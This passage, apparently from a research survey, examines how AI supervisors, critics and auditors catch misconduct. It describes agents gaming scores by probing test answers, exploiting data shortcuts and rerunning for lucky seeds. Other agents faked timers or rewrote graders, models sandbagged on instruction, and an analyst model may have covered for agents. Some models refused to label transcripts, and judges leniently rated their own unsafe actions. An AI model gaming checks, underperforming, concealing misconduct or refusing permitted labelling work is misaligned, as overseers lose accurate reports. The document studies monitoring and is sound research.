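If the supervisor has to stay ahead of the worker, it might also have to be at least as large. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) reached this conclusion while training a model to write out the reasoning behind answers whose original reasoning was hidden. A critic learned to tell this generated reasoning from real examples, and the generator learned to write reasoning that the critic would take for real. Wang first tried a critic smaller than the generator. Within a few hundred steps it had "fitted shortcuts", and although it scored well on new examples, the generator learned nothing from it. Wang then used a critic at least as large as the generator, and stopped its initial training once it could tell the two kinds of reasoning apart by a modest margin.

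This is one independent researcher's remark about a failed attempt, with no model sizes or figures. The smaller critic could evidently do the task it was trained for. Perhaps it relied on a superficial sign of generated text, such as a favourite phrase, which gave the generator no information about reasoning. A larger critic could do this too. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) warn that any critic trained to tell human from machine text may rely on wordiness or formatting. They reduce the risk by choosing what the critic can see.

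Other small critics have helped larger workers, as Caddie's did. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, comments from a 3.8-billion-parameter model raised a 14-billion-parameter worker's score on following instructions from 61.6% to 72.1%. On difficult science questions, the gain was only 1.5 points. But the experiment didn't test how well the worker would do if it tried again without a critique. When the researchers reused critiques that had led the worker to change a right answer to a wrong one, the instruction-following score still reached 68.3%, so much of the gain may come from the second attempt.

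The conflict may have more to do with the critic's task than with its size. A small critic that writes "check the annual plans" can rely on the worker to know how, and a capable worker can ignore a bad suggestion. Wang's generator could learn only from the critic's verdict, so an uninformative verdict gave it nothing to learn from. The rewards also differed. Caddie's critic was rewarded when the worker got the right answer, and *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* trained its larger models only on critiques that had led to a right answer. Wang's critic was rewarded for identifying where a text came from, which it could do without understanding the reasoning. Wang's generator was also being trained to fool the critic, while Caddie's worker stayed frozen.

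This explanation is untested. Researchers could check it by having the same small critic write comments in one experiment and give verdicts on the same problems in another. If the explanation is right, the comments should help a larger worker even where the verdicts do not.

### When supervisor and worker drift together

Joint training can also make a supervisor worse. The supervisor and the worker may settle on a standard that has little to do with the real goal. For example, a critic might come to approve any patch with tidy code and a confident explanation, and the coding agent it supervises might learn to produce such patches. Each agent's behavior would then look like evidence that the other was improving.

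The proposal for oversight leagues tries to rule this out by making the two sides opponents, but that works only if something outside the pair can detect when the worker has fooled the evaluator. In ECHO and in Kim and colleagues' method, the critic gets a higher reward when the worker's revisions score better, so both benefit from an error in the scoring. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a biased scorer could mislead the critic and the worker in the same way. Kim and colleagues compared their judge with Claude Opus 4.8, and the two agreed on 77.9% of the pairs where both had a preference. This supports the judge's reliability at the start of training, but the test used critiques from an untrained critic, so it doesn't show whether the judge remained reliable after the critic had been trained on its scores.

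*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of drift, using an image generator that also scores how well its own pictures match a request. In one version the judge was frozen, and in the other it shared the generator's changing parameters. In both, the generator's scores for itself rose while outside measures of quality fell. On GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their descriptions, the frozen-judge version lost 7.6 points and the shared-judge version lost 9.4. The pictures still looked good, but details were wrong, such as a van instead of the requested truck.

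The shared judge had become worse at ranking images. Chen and Pan tested it on the same pairs of good and bad images throughout training, and its ranking score fell from 0.812 to 0.630, where 0.5 is guessing. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports a similar failure in a language model that checked its own answers. The model drifted toward approving nearly everything, and its score on following instructions fell by about 19 points in 400 steps. When worker and verifier share parameters, the reward can rise because the answers improve or because the verifier becomes more lenient, and training favours both. A separate critic is less prone to this problem, but it could drift in a similar way if its training labels came only from itself and the worker.

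Retraining the judge on its own verdicts did not solve the problem. Chen and Pan did this five times with a frozen judge, using the generator's latest images. Each time, the judge's agreement with a panel of outside scorers recovered briefly and then fell again, and the best correlation declined from 0.50 after the first update to 0.19 after the last. Even a small number of outside scores worked much better. A generator trained with a judge locked early in training and outside scores for only one image in sixteen did better than one trained on outside scores for every image.

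A supervisor can also learn by comparing a worker's solutions with human examples. Damani and colleagues trained a worker on number puzzles using a checker with a deliberate flaw. When the reward came only from the checker, the worker learned to exploit the flaw. When the reward also depended on a critic that kept learning to distinguish the worker's solutions from human ones, the worker's true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, with little reward hacking.

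To detect drift, a company needs measurements that neither model can influence. A fixed set of cases with known answers shows whether the supervisor's judgement has changed, but it can miss that this judgement has become less reliable on the worker's newer output. Chen and Pan's frozen judge kept its score of 0.812 on the fixed pairs, but on the generator's current images, the correlation between its scores and the outside panel's fell from 0.76 to 0.18. So the company also needs correct labels for some of the worker's latest output. *Maestro Order* (2026) recommends continually re-estimating how often a verifier approves bad work, using new labels, later outcomes and human spot checks.

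Pairing a critic and its worker with new partners can reveal whether they rely on conventions that only they share. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents that trained together learned to coordinate, but the coordination failed with other partners. A critic whose advice helps only its own worker isn't necessarily faulty, since Kim and colleagues' critics were also most useful to the workers they had trained for. But an engineer or another model should be able to confirm the critic's factual claims, such as a report that annual plans are safe.

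For the billing software, the company could plant new kinds of fault every month, have engineers check a random sample of approved patches, and count how many customers are charged twice. If the critic approves a growing share of the agent's patches but the number of double charges stays the same, the critic and the agent have probably learned to agree with each other without getting better at their jobs.

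## Can a weaker supervisor train a stronger model?

Suppose the company buys a much more capable coding agent but keeps its old critic. Some of the agent's best patches work in ways the critic can't follow, so the critic marks them wrong. If the agent learns to match the critic's verdicts, it becomes no better at the job than the critic.

If a chain of AI supervisors begins with people and is meant to reach models more capable than people, some supervisor in the chain has to train a model that is better than itself at the task. Using a less capable model to train or check a more capable one is called weak-to-strong supervision.

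A weaker supervisor might be able to train a stronger model because the stronger model may have already learned most of what it needs. A model that can write complicated programs can probably tell, at least roughly, whether a program does what its user asked. The supervisor then only has to show it what to look for, and labels with some mistakes may be good enough for that. But the stronger model could instead learn to predict the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes.

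### OpenAI's 2023 experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with small models standing in for people. For each task, they did the following:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples. This was the weak supervisor, and some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a strong model on the weak supervisor's labels.
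3. They trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (strong model's score with weak labels − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (strong model's score with correct labels − weak supervisor's score)

In a hypothetical example, the weak supervisor gets 60% of answers right and the strong model gets 80% after training on correct labels, so the gap is 20 points. If the strong model reaches 64.6% after training on the supervisor's labels instead, it has recovered 4.6 of those points, or 0.23 of the gap. If it reaches 79.4%, it has recovered 0.97. A negative result means the strong model ended up worse than its supervisor. The measure is unreliable when the gap is small. If the strong model reached only 62% with correct labels, the gap would be 2 points, and a one-point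 change in its score with the supervisor's labels would change the result by 0.5.

When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. Burns and colleagues then added a training term that rewards the strong model for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's label, and GPT-4 recovered nearly 80%.

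This technique doesn't always help. EleutherAI, a research group, repeated the experiment with several variations and found possible signs of consistent improvement only from the confidence term. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a student trained this way by GPT-2 recovered 0.61 of the gap on one set of science questions but −0.11 on a set of yes-or-no questions.

Results were worst when the models had to predict which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer, the task closest to supervision. The strong models usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap. When the strong model was far ahead of its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training examples once, because it began copying the supervisor's mistakes.

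A supervisor's systematic mistakes are more dangerous than random ones because they form a pattern that a strong model can learn. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites theoretical work that attributes the limits of weak supervision partly to these inherited errors. It also cites evidence that confidently wrong labels do the most damage when the new examples differ from those the supervisor learned from.

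Burns and colleagues also tested a short chain of models, in which the weakest trained a slightly stronger one, which then labelled examples for the next, and so on up to the largest. On chess puzzles, using two intermediate models worked much better than having the weakest model train the largest directly. The improvement was small on the language benchmarks, and there was none on predicting people's preferences.

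The experiment may also have been easier than the real problem. The strong models were trained on a lot of text by people who could do these tasks, whereas a superhuman model may have no superhuman answers in its training data. It would also have learned a lot about how people think, so human mistakes could be easier for it to imitate than a small model's mistakes.

### Nine Claude agents look for better methods

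By April 2026, Anthropic had given the problem to AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes an experiment in which a model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a stronger one with 4 billion. The task was again to predict which of two chat replies people preferred.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem. Each had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. The agents shared findings on a forum and exchanged code, and a remote server returned the share of the gap that each attempt had recovered. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, the agents had recovered 0.97 of the gap. The total cost was about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

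The starting directions mattered a lot. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without them soon settled on similar ideas and scored lower, at almost three times the researchers' score. Prescribing a fixed sequence of steps also hurt performance, because it kept the agents from trying a small experiment before committing to a large one.

One of the methods they found, Overlap Density, recovered 0.75 of the gap by training on only half of the weak labels. It chooses that half using the strong model's internal representation of each example, a list of numbers that is similar for examples the model treats as alike. A program compares each example's label with the labels of similar examples. If the weak supervisor chose the more detailed reply in one example and in nearly all the similar ones, the label fits a consistent pattern. If most of the similar examples'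 labels disagree with it, the label is more likely to be a one-off mistake.

The program also gives higher scores to examples that have many close neighbours, those whose labels it can predict from the strong model's representation, and those the weak supervisor labelled with moderate confidence. Very high confidence can mean the supervisor relied on a shortcut, while very low confidence suggests a guess. The strong model then trains on the half of the examples with the highest combined scores.

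This method doesn't use labels known to be correct, but it should work better against scattered mistakes than consistent ones. If the weak supervisor mislabels a whole group of similar examples in the same way, the labels all agree and the program may keep them.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the two researchers were tuning existing methods and had far fewer hours. The agents could also score as many attempts as they liked on the test set, so some of the 0.97 may come from choosing methods that happened to do well on those examples. But that can't explain most of the improvement, because the best method also did well on mathematics.

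### Uneven transfer and unexpected cheating

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, adjusting only the methods' settings. In these tasks, the weak and strong models judged whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. The agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code result was about twice what the researchers' methods had achieved. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on what the strong model could do before any training, and that model was much weaker at judging code.

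A trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, was less successful. The method improved the model's predictions of which replies were more helpful by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had recovered 0.78 of the gap, so the method that recovered 0.97 apparently remains untested at production scale. The method tested on Sonnet 4 corrects doubtful weak labels using the strong model's own preference between the two replies. Sonnet 4's preferences were too slight to correct much, at least when it was asked to answer with a single letter. Letting it reason first might have helped, but the researchers did not try this.

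The agents also found ways to score well without improving supervision at all:

- **Shortcuts in the data.** On mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so an agent could ignore the weak supervisor and choose that. On code, an agent grouped the solutions by which model had written them and worked out which groups were more often correct.
- **Lucky runs.** An agent repeated the same training with different random starting points, kept the best result and used that model to train the next one.
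- **Stolen answers.** An agent changed its prediction on one test example and left the rest alone. If the score rose, the new prediction was right. It did this for the five examples it was least sure about.
- **Running the code.** When the task was to judge whether a program was correct, agents wrote tests and ran it.

Running the program would be sensible for a real code reviewer, but it was cheating here because the experiment was about learning from a weak supervisor, and it replaced that supervisor.

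The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as around ten over hundreds of hours. Tests on harder or differently sourced examples did not reliably expose the shortcuts, because some worked on those examples too. Anthropic detected and disqualified the cheating entries, and recommends that people inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers.

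### The researchers' score also has to be right

The nine agents were trying to improve a form of supervision meant for tasks where nobody has the correct answers. But to tell whether they were succeeding, they needed a score based on correct answers. Anthropic chose the problem partly because such a score was available.

The experiment still requires a trustworthy judge, but for the agents designing the training rather than for the model being trained. Once the agents have a reliable score, they can search for better methods far faster than people can. If the score has a flaw, they can also find it quickly.

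Anthropic hopes that methods discovered on tasks with correct answers will also work on tasks without them, such as judging whether a research plan is good. The result on mathematics is encouraging, but the code result shows that a method can fail on a new task. The researchers could detect that failure only because the new task also had correct answers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure whether a skill has carried over to a task on which they cannot judge performance.

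They also expect the problem to grow when agents begin to design the measures. People designed the "performance gap recovered" measure, and the Claude agents only tried to increase it. If an agent proposes a measure with a subtle flaw, every later agent that optimises for it will inherit the flaw. Wen and colleagues agree that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

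### Reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour

Anthropic's next experiment gave its automated researchers a broader set of scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small public models. Each team worked on one behaviour for up to 48 hours.

An agent first reads its teammates' results and a survey of earlier research. It then writes a short paper describing its next method before seeing how that method performs, so it can't change its explanation afterwards. A monitoring model checks the code, and the agent then trains the small model for about half an hour on a single chip. The agent may not use test questions or have the small model copy Claude or any other stronger model.

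A separate program measures how much of the gap to a perfect score the method has closed on each of three to five benchmarks. It combines the results with a geometric mean, so a method has to improve on every benchmark. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, an ordinary average would be 53%, but the geometric mean is zero. The program also rejects methods that clearly damage the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

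The table shows the best accepted method for each behaviour, using figures from the paper's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
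| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
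| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The agents could have been fitting their methods to the benchmarks, so Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each behaviour from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. Selected methods also improved models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The trained models also behaved better in almost all tests with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. This is better evidence of transfer than the April experiment, although even the larger models had at most 14 billion parameters.

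For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each team of agents typically tried 150 or more methods and kept the best.

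The headline numbers are also easy to misread. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. But the 85% is an average of the best methods from several searches, while the 20% is an average of all six human ideas. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results, even when each of the five agents received a different one. In the April study, by contrast, different starting directions helped a great deal. The August agents all started with a literature survey, which may have made outside suggestions less useful.

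A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, a lower rate than one might expect after April. In most of these cases, agents resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. But Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed the suspected cases, so the agents and their reviewer may share blind spots. Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

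Most of this study used a strong model to train weaker ones, but in one trial Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. That version had received some safety training but lacked most of what Anthropic normally gives. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on Petri's tests, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

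This is close to what a chain of AI supervisors would require, with each model preparing a slightly stronger successor. But Petri scored Opus 4.8's behaviour, so Sonnet 5 did not have to judge it alone. The 65% also comes from the same kind of test that Sonnet 5 was optimising for, and nobody checked whether the better behaviour would survive further reinforcement learning. New or rare kinds of misbehaviour might have no test to optimise for.

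### When the weak model only comments

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* gives the weak model an easier task than OpenAI's experiment did. The weak model only comments on the strong model's work and doesn't have to identify the right answer. Unlike writing instructions for a larger model, as the small teachers did, this method changes the strong model's parameters, so the strong model can later work without the comments.

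The technique is called on-policy critique distillation. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The strong model answers each question eight times.
2. The weak model comments on every answer. It might point out a missing condition or suggest checking an unusual case.
3. The strong model revises each answer with the comment in view.
4. The program keeps a comment only if the revised answer is correct and the comment is relevant and useful.
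5. For each comment it keeps, the program applies on-policy distillation to the original answer, with the strong model as its own teacher. The teacher sees the comment and the student does not, so training makes the model's choices without the comment more like those it would make with it.

Suppose a weak critic asks the coding agent whether its patch covers every kind of subscription. The critic may not know how annual billing works, but the agent does, and the question makes the agent less likely to write code that handles only monthly plans. The goal of training is to make the agent just as unlikely to write such code when nobody asks.

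The table shows average accuracy over eight attempts per question, without any comments.

| Task | Strong model | Weak critic | Before training | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 14 billion parameters | 3.8 billion | 61.60% | 68.74% | 68.69% |
| Difficult science questions | 4 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 38.22% | 42.67% | 39.26% |

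The strong model kept roughly two thirds of the improvement in following instructions that live comments had given it in the earlier test. The science result is much weaker. The final gain was one point, or about one of the 121 test questions. The model had been better halfway through, but a developer would need correct answers to know that. The paper suggests that science questions need every step to be right, so a useful hint often isn't enough.

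The fourth step also limits what the method proves, because somebody must know the correct answers to keep only the comments that lead to them. The main results compare the trained model only with its starting point, so it's unclear how much of its improvement came from the comments and how much from the filter. A fairer test of weak supervision would let the weak model choose which comments to keep.

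Without that filter, bad advice could enter the training. In one experiment, the strong model had 16 attempts at each science question. It answered 83.8% of the questions correctly at least once without comments, and 90.4% with the weak model's comments. When the researchers deliberately reused comments that had led the model to abandon right answers, the figure fell to 83.3%.

The method should also fail when the strong model lacks the knowledge it needs, since a comment such as "check this step" cannot supply it. The weak model also cannot prompt the correction of a fault it would never mention. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* cites work by Yang and colleagues (2025) on strong models that satisfied a weak supervisor on questions the supervisor understood but remained misaligned on questions it did not.

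Finally, the strong model has to be trying to do the task. A coding agent could deliberately keep a hidden flaw by fixing only the problems the critic mentioned. Good results with a cooperative student do not show how often a weak overseer would catch a stronger opponent.

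## How reliable are AI supervisors when their verdicts are checked?

The most direct way to measure how often an AI supervisor catches misconduct is to give it cases that people have already judged. Suppose a company keeps a transcript of everything its coding agent does, including its reasoning, its commands and their results. Engineers read a few thousand transcripts and mark the ones where the agent cheated. An AI auditor, a verifier that searches transcripts for misconduct, then reads the same transcripts without seeing the engineers' marks.

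An auditor's catch rate is the share of bad transcripts it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of acceptable ones it wrongly flags. Neither figure means much without the other, since an auditor that flags everything catches all the cheating. Most auditors give each transcript a score, and the company decides what score triggers an investigation. A lower threshold catches more cheating but raises more false alarms, so researchers usually compare auditors at the same false-positive rate.

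### Tests against human labels

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, built a public collection for this purpose called *MALT* (2025). It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts and found 1,014 harmless and 1,676 with some behaviour of interest. METR tested auditors only on the reviewed transcripts, because it estimated that about 6% of the others were mislabelled.

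The tests covered reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The reward hacking tests used 103 transcripts in which a model tried to get around a task's rules without being asked to. In one, the agent was supposed to make a training script run faster. It skipped the training and submitted a link to the original model as the result.

The auditor read each transcript in pieces and gave a score from 0 to 10. Each piece included the transcript's first five messages as a reminder of the task. METR compared auditors at a 5% false-positive rate, which produced roughly as many false alarms as its staff could check during an evaluation. A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table shows the best auditors' catch rates.

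| Behaviour | METR, October 2025 | Hall and Thompson, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 87% | Nearly all |
| Sandbagging | 78% | About 80% |

Auditors got much better at catching reward hacking in that year but hardly better at catching sandbagging. A likely reason is that sandbagging can leave less evidence for a more capable auditor to find. An agent that cheats on a programming task usually has to write the cheat into its code, while one that deliberately underperforms may leave no trace except in its reasoning. When METR hid the reasoning from its auditors, they caught about as much reward hacking as before but noticeably less sandbagging.

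In some of the early failures, auditors missed obvious cheating. An agent that had to speed up a program instead changed the clock to make the program appear to run a thousand times faster, and described this in a comment as a "performance trick". An auditor running on OpenAI's o4-mini gave the transcript a score of 0 and reported that the agent had not interfered with any timers. In a case from the rerun, OpenAI's o3 model rewrote the function that graded its work so that every submission would pass. Every auditor caught this, partly because o3 had explained the trick in its reasoning.

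The auditors also rarely gave scores between the two extremes, which makes the threshold hard to adjust. If an auditor gives 3% of acceptable transcripts a 10, any threshold that still flags transcripts will have a false-positive rate of at least 3%.

METR used the same simple instructions for every auditor and barely refined them, so a company that put in more effort could probably do better. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a more careful procedure. For each kind of misconduct, the researchers gave Claude Fable a short description and some annotated transcripts, and had it draft a rubric with a definition, a decision procedure and worked examples. The auditor could mark a case as a "tough call". The researchers tried the rubrics on 100 random transcripts, checked some of the cases flagged as severe, and rewrote the rubrics over several rounds. Checking flagged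 cases helps reduce false alarms but doesn't reveal what the auditor missed, so they also used a small set of transcripts labelled by hand.

False alarms may also be more common in real use than in METR's main tests, which compared bad transcripts only with entirely harmless ones. Working agents often do odd but acceptable things, such as trying every possible answer to a small puzzle.

Newer models don't always make usable auditors. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that different wording would have prevented the refusals, but they kept METR's instructions so that the results would be comparable. A company that replaced its auditor with a newer model could end up with unaudited transcripts.

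### Sandbagging on request

The figure of about 80% for sandbagging needs more caution than the one for reward hacking, because METR had to create the cases itself. METR searched existing transcripts and found models that gave up early, which can be innocent, but no severe sandbagging. It therefore instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse them on a pretext or stop short of the answer, and to avoid being caught through its code or replies. METR chose this model because its full reasoning was visible and it followed such instructions more reliably than the alternatives.

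The reasoning often revealed that the model had been told to sabotage the task. METR had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, edit these passages, so that "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". METR applied the same editing process to all the transcripts, including the honest ones, so that an auditor could not succeed just by noticing which had been edited. A check of 100 transcripts found no faulty edits.

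In the resulting transcripts, one model plans its sabotage in writing, often quite openly. An auditor that catches 80% of these has shown that it can recognise a stated intention, but a model that sandbagged for its own reasons might never state one. METR also tested the auditors on reasoning that another model had rewritten to be shorter, vaguer or in a mixture of languages, and they did about as well. This is only mildly reassuring, because the rewriting could leave the intention in place. The example of vague reasoning that METR provided to guide the rewriting still contained the word "sabotage".

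METR warns against relying on transcripts to catch sandbagging. A careful sandbagger could behave like a weaker model, and a single deliberate failure by a strong model looks the same as a genuine failure by a weak one. In an exercise where one team hid sandbagging models among honest ones, this disguise fooled the investigators who had only the models' outputs. Training on one correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement was not proof of sandbagging.

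The company may learn more by comparing the agent's ordinary work with its work on tasks that look like tests, much as Transluce proposes. A gap between the two would be suspicious even if each failure looked innocent on its own.

### When misconduct is rare

Bad transcripts outnumber harmless ones in METR's reviewed set, because METR went looking for them. In a company's own records they should be a small minority, and this changes what a flag means. Suppose its agents produce 100,000 transcripts a month and cheat in 1% of them. With a catch rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the auditor would sort them as follows:

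| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,900 | 94,100 | 100,000 |

Only 16% of the flagged transcripts contain cheating. The auditor is still useful because people can read 5,900 transcripts instead of 100,000 and see nearly all the cheating. But at ten minutes per transcript, this takes more than 980 hours a month, most of it spent on agents that did nothing wrong.

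The share of flags that are real falls as the agents cheat less. If they cheat in only 0.1% of transcripts, the same auditor produces 95 real catches and 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in fifty is real. To make half the flags real at the original 1% rate of cheating, the company would need a false-positive rate just below 1%. It could achieve that by raising the threshold for a flag, but the auditor would then catch less than 95% of the cheating.

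In their own tests, Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they had to sift through. They conclude that the models they tested are impractical where nearly every case has to be caught, but extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is.

An auditor can be good at the second job and bad at the first because an estimate doesn't require anyone to know which flags are real. The company only needs to know how often the auditor makes each kind of mistake:

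true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, the auditor flagged 5.9% of transcripts, so the estimated rate of cheating is (5.9% − 5%) ÷ (95% − 5%) = 1%. This is the correct rate, although the company hasn't identified which transcripts contain cheating.

This works much better for common behaviour than for rare behaviour. If the false-positive rate is really 4.5%, the true share of cheating is about 1.5%, and if it is 5.5%, the true share is about 0.4%. An error of half a point in either direction can therefore change the estimate more than threefold. Measuring a false-positive rate of 5% to within half a point would take about 7,300 transcripts labelled as harmless. With 1,014, the number METR reviewed, the uncertainty is about 1.3 points in either direction, which is more than the total share of cheating in the example.

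Having people read a random sample of the flagged transcripts takes less work. If they read 300 and find that 48 show real cheating, the company can estimate that the auditor has caught about 940 cheats in all, probably between 700 and 1,200. This calculation doesn't use the false-positive rate, but it leaves out the 50 cheats that the auditor missed. Those are very hard to find by sampling, because only about one in every 1,900 unflagged transcripts contains one.

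Comparing two agents is easier still. If the auditor flags 5.9% of the old coding agent's transcripts and 6.8% of its replacement's, the replacement cheats in about one percentage point more of its work. Any error in the false-positive rate affects both figures and mostly cancels out, as long as the rate is the same for both agents. The rates could differ if the new agent writes in a style that the auditor wrongly flags more often.

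Some missed cases matter much more than others. A company could tolerate fifty unnoticed shortcuts in its help pages, but not one unnoticed theft of customers' card numbers, even if the monthly average were accurate.

### An investigation that relied on AI analysts

People sometimes need to know what particular agents did and why, but there is far too much to read. Three outside researchers faced this problem when they investigated serious unauthorised activity by a large group of agents at OpenAI. Two of them work at METR and one at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They describe their method in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

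They had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They delegated most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents often managed large teams of sub-agents. They used about $400,000 worth of the model, which OpenAI provided free.

The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not always put the important findings first. The researchers checked what they could, but short transcript excerpts rarely made sense out of context, so they had to trust much of what the analysts wrote.

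Some of the analysts' mistakes were ordinary. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. A search of every transcript for one kind of tampering missed several examples.

A more worrying fault was that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent described a malicious software change in innocent-sounding terms, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers had another analyst review the episode, and it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, partly because other agents in the group had approved the change.

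This complicates the finding that auditors do better when they can read an agent's reasoning. The reasoning may contain a confession, as it did in METR's sandbagging cases, but it also contains the agent's excuses, which an auditor may accept. Wijk and colleagues worried that their own impressions had become too charitable as a result. They also thought the analysts might have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

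The researchers also could not rule out that the analysts had deceived them. GPT-5.6 Sol had knowingly taken part in unwanted activity during the incident, and reading about that activity might have made it more inclined to cover for the agents involved. The researchers saw no specific case of lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed one.

They could be more confident about questions that had a checkable answer. To find out whether they had most of the relevant transcripts, for example, they tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. They also tested their method of dating events against 20 exact times supplied by OpenAI. They had no comparable test of whether an analyst had chosen representative anecdotes.

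Better instructions to the analysts helped somewhat. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But no human team could have got through the material in six days, so without the unreliable analysis there would realistically have been hardly any.

### Judging one's own work

In METR's tests, the auditor reviewed each transcript as someone else's work. Many products instead ask an agent to check what it has just done. For example, after the coding agent writes the billing patch, the company might ask it in the same conversation whether the patch is correct.

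Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether this changes the verdict. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to judge an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model took it. They showed models the same action in three ways:

- **In a new conversation.** The user presents the patch and asks for a rating.
- **In a follow-up question.** The patch appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
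- **In the same reply.** The model writes the patch and rates it straight away.

The researchers also varied who had actually produced the action. In some tests the model rated its own work, while in others they inserted work by another model or a person into the conversation as though the model had written it. This separates the effect of the format from the effect of the model recognising its own work.

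In one test, the judge rated repairs to real software, using only problems that a weaker model had failed to solve. A repair counted as working if it passed the software's tests. The table shows how reliably the judge rated working repairs above faulty ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| How the judge saw the repair | The judge's own repair | Another model's repair |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | – |
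| Follow-up question | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same reply | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The fall from 0.99 to 0.89 means that the judge put the faulty repair ahead in about 11 of every 100 pairs, up from about 1 in 100. Its ratings rose more for faulty repairs than for working ones, which made it worse at telling them apart.

Other tests covered safety. Khullar and colleagues hid comments in the software that encouraged the model to write insecure code, and kept the cases where it did. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation implied that the model had written it. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large changes in the other direction, with the model rating its own action as riskier, were five to ten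 times less common.

Telling the judge who had written the patch made little difference. When the patch was presented in a new conversation, average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of 10 whether the instructions said the judge wrote it, said another model wrote it, or named no author. Letting the judge reason at greater length did not reliably help.

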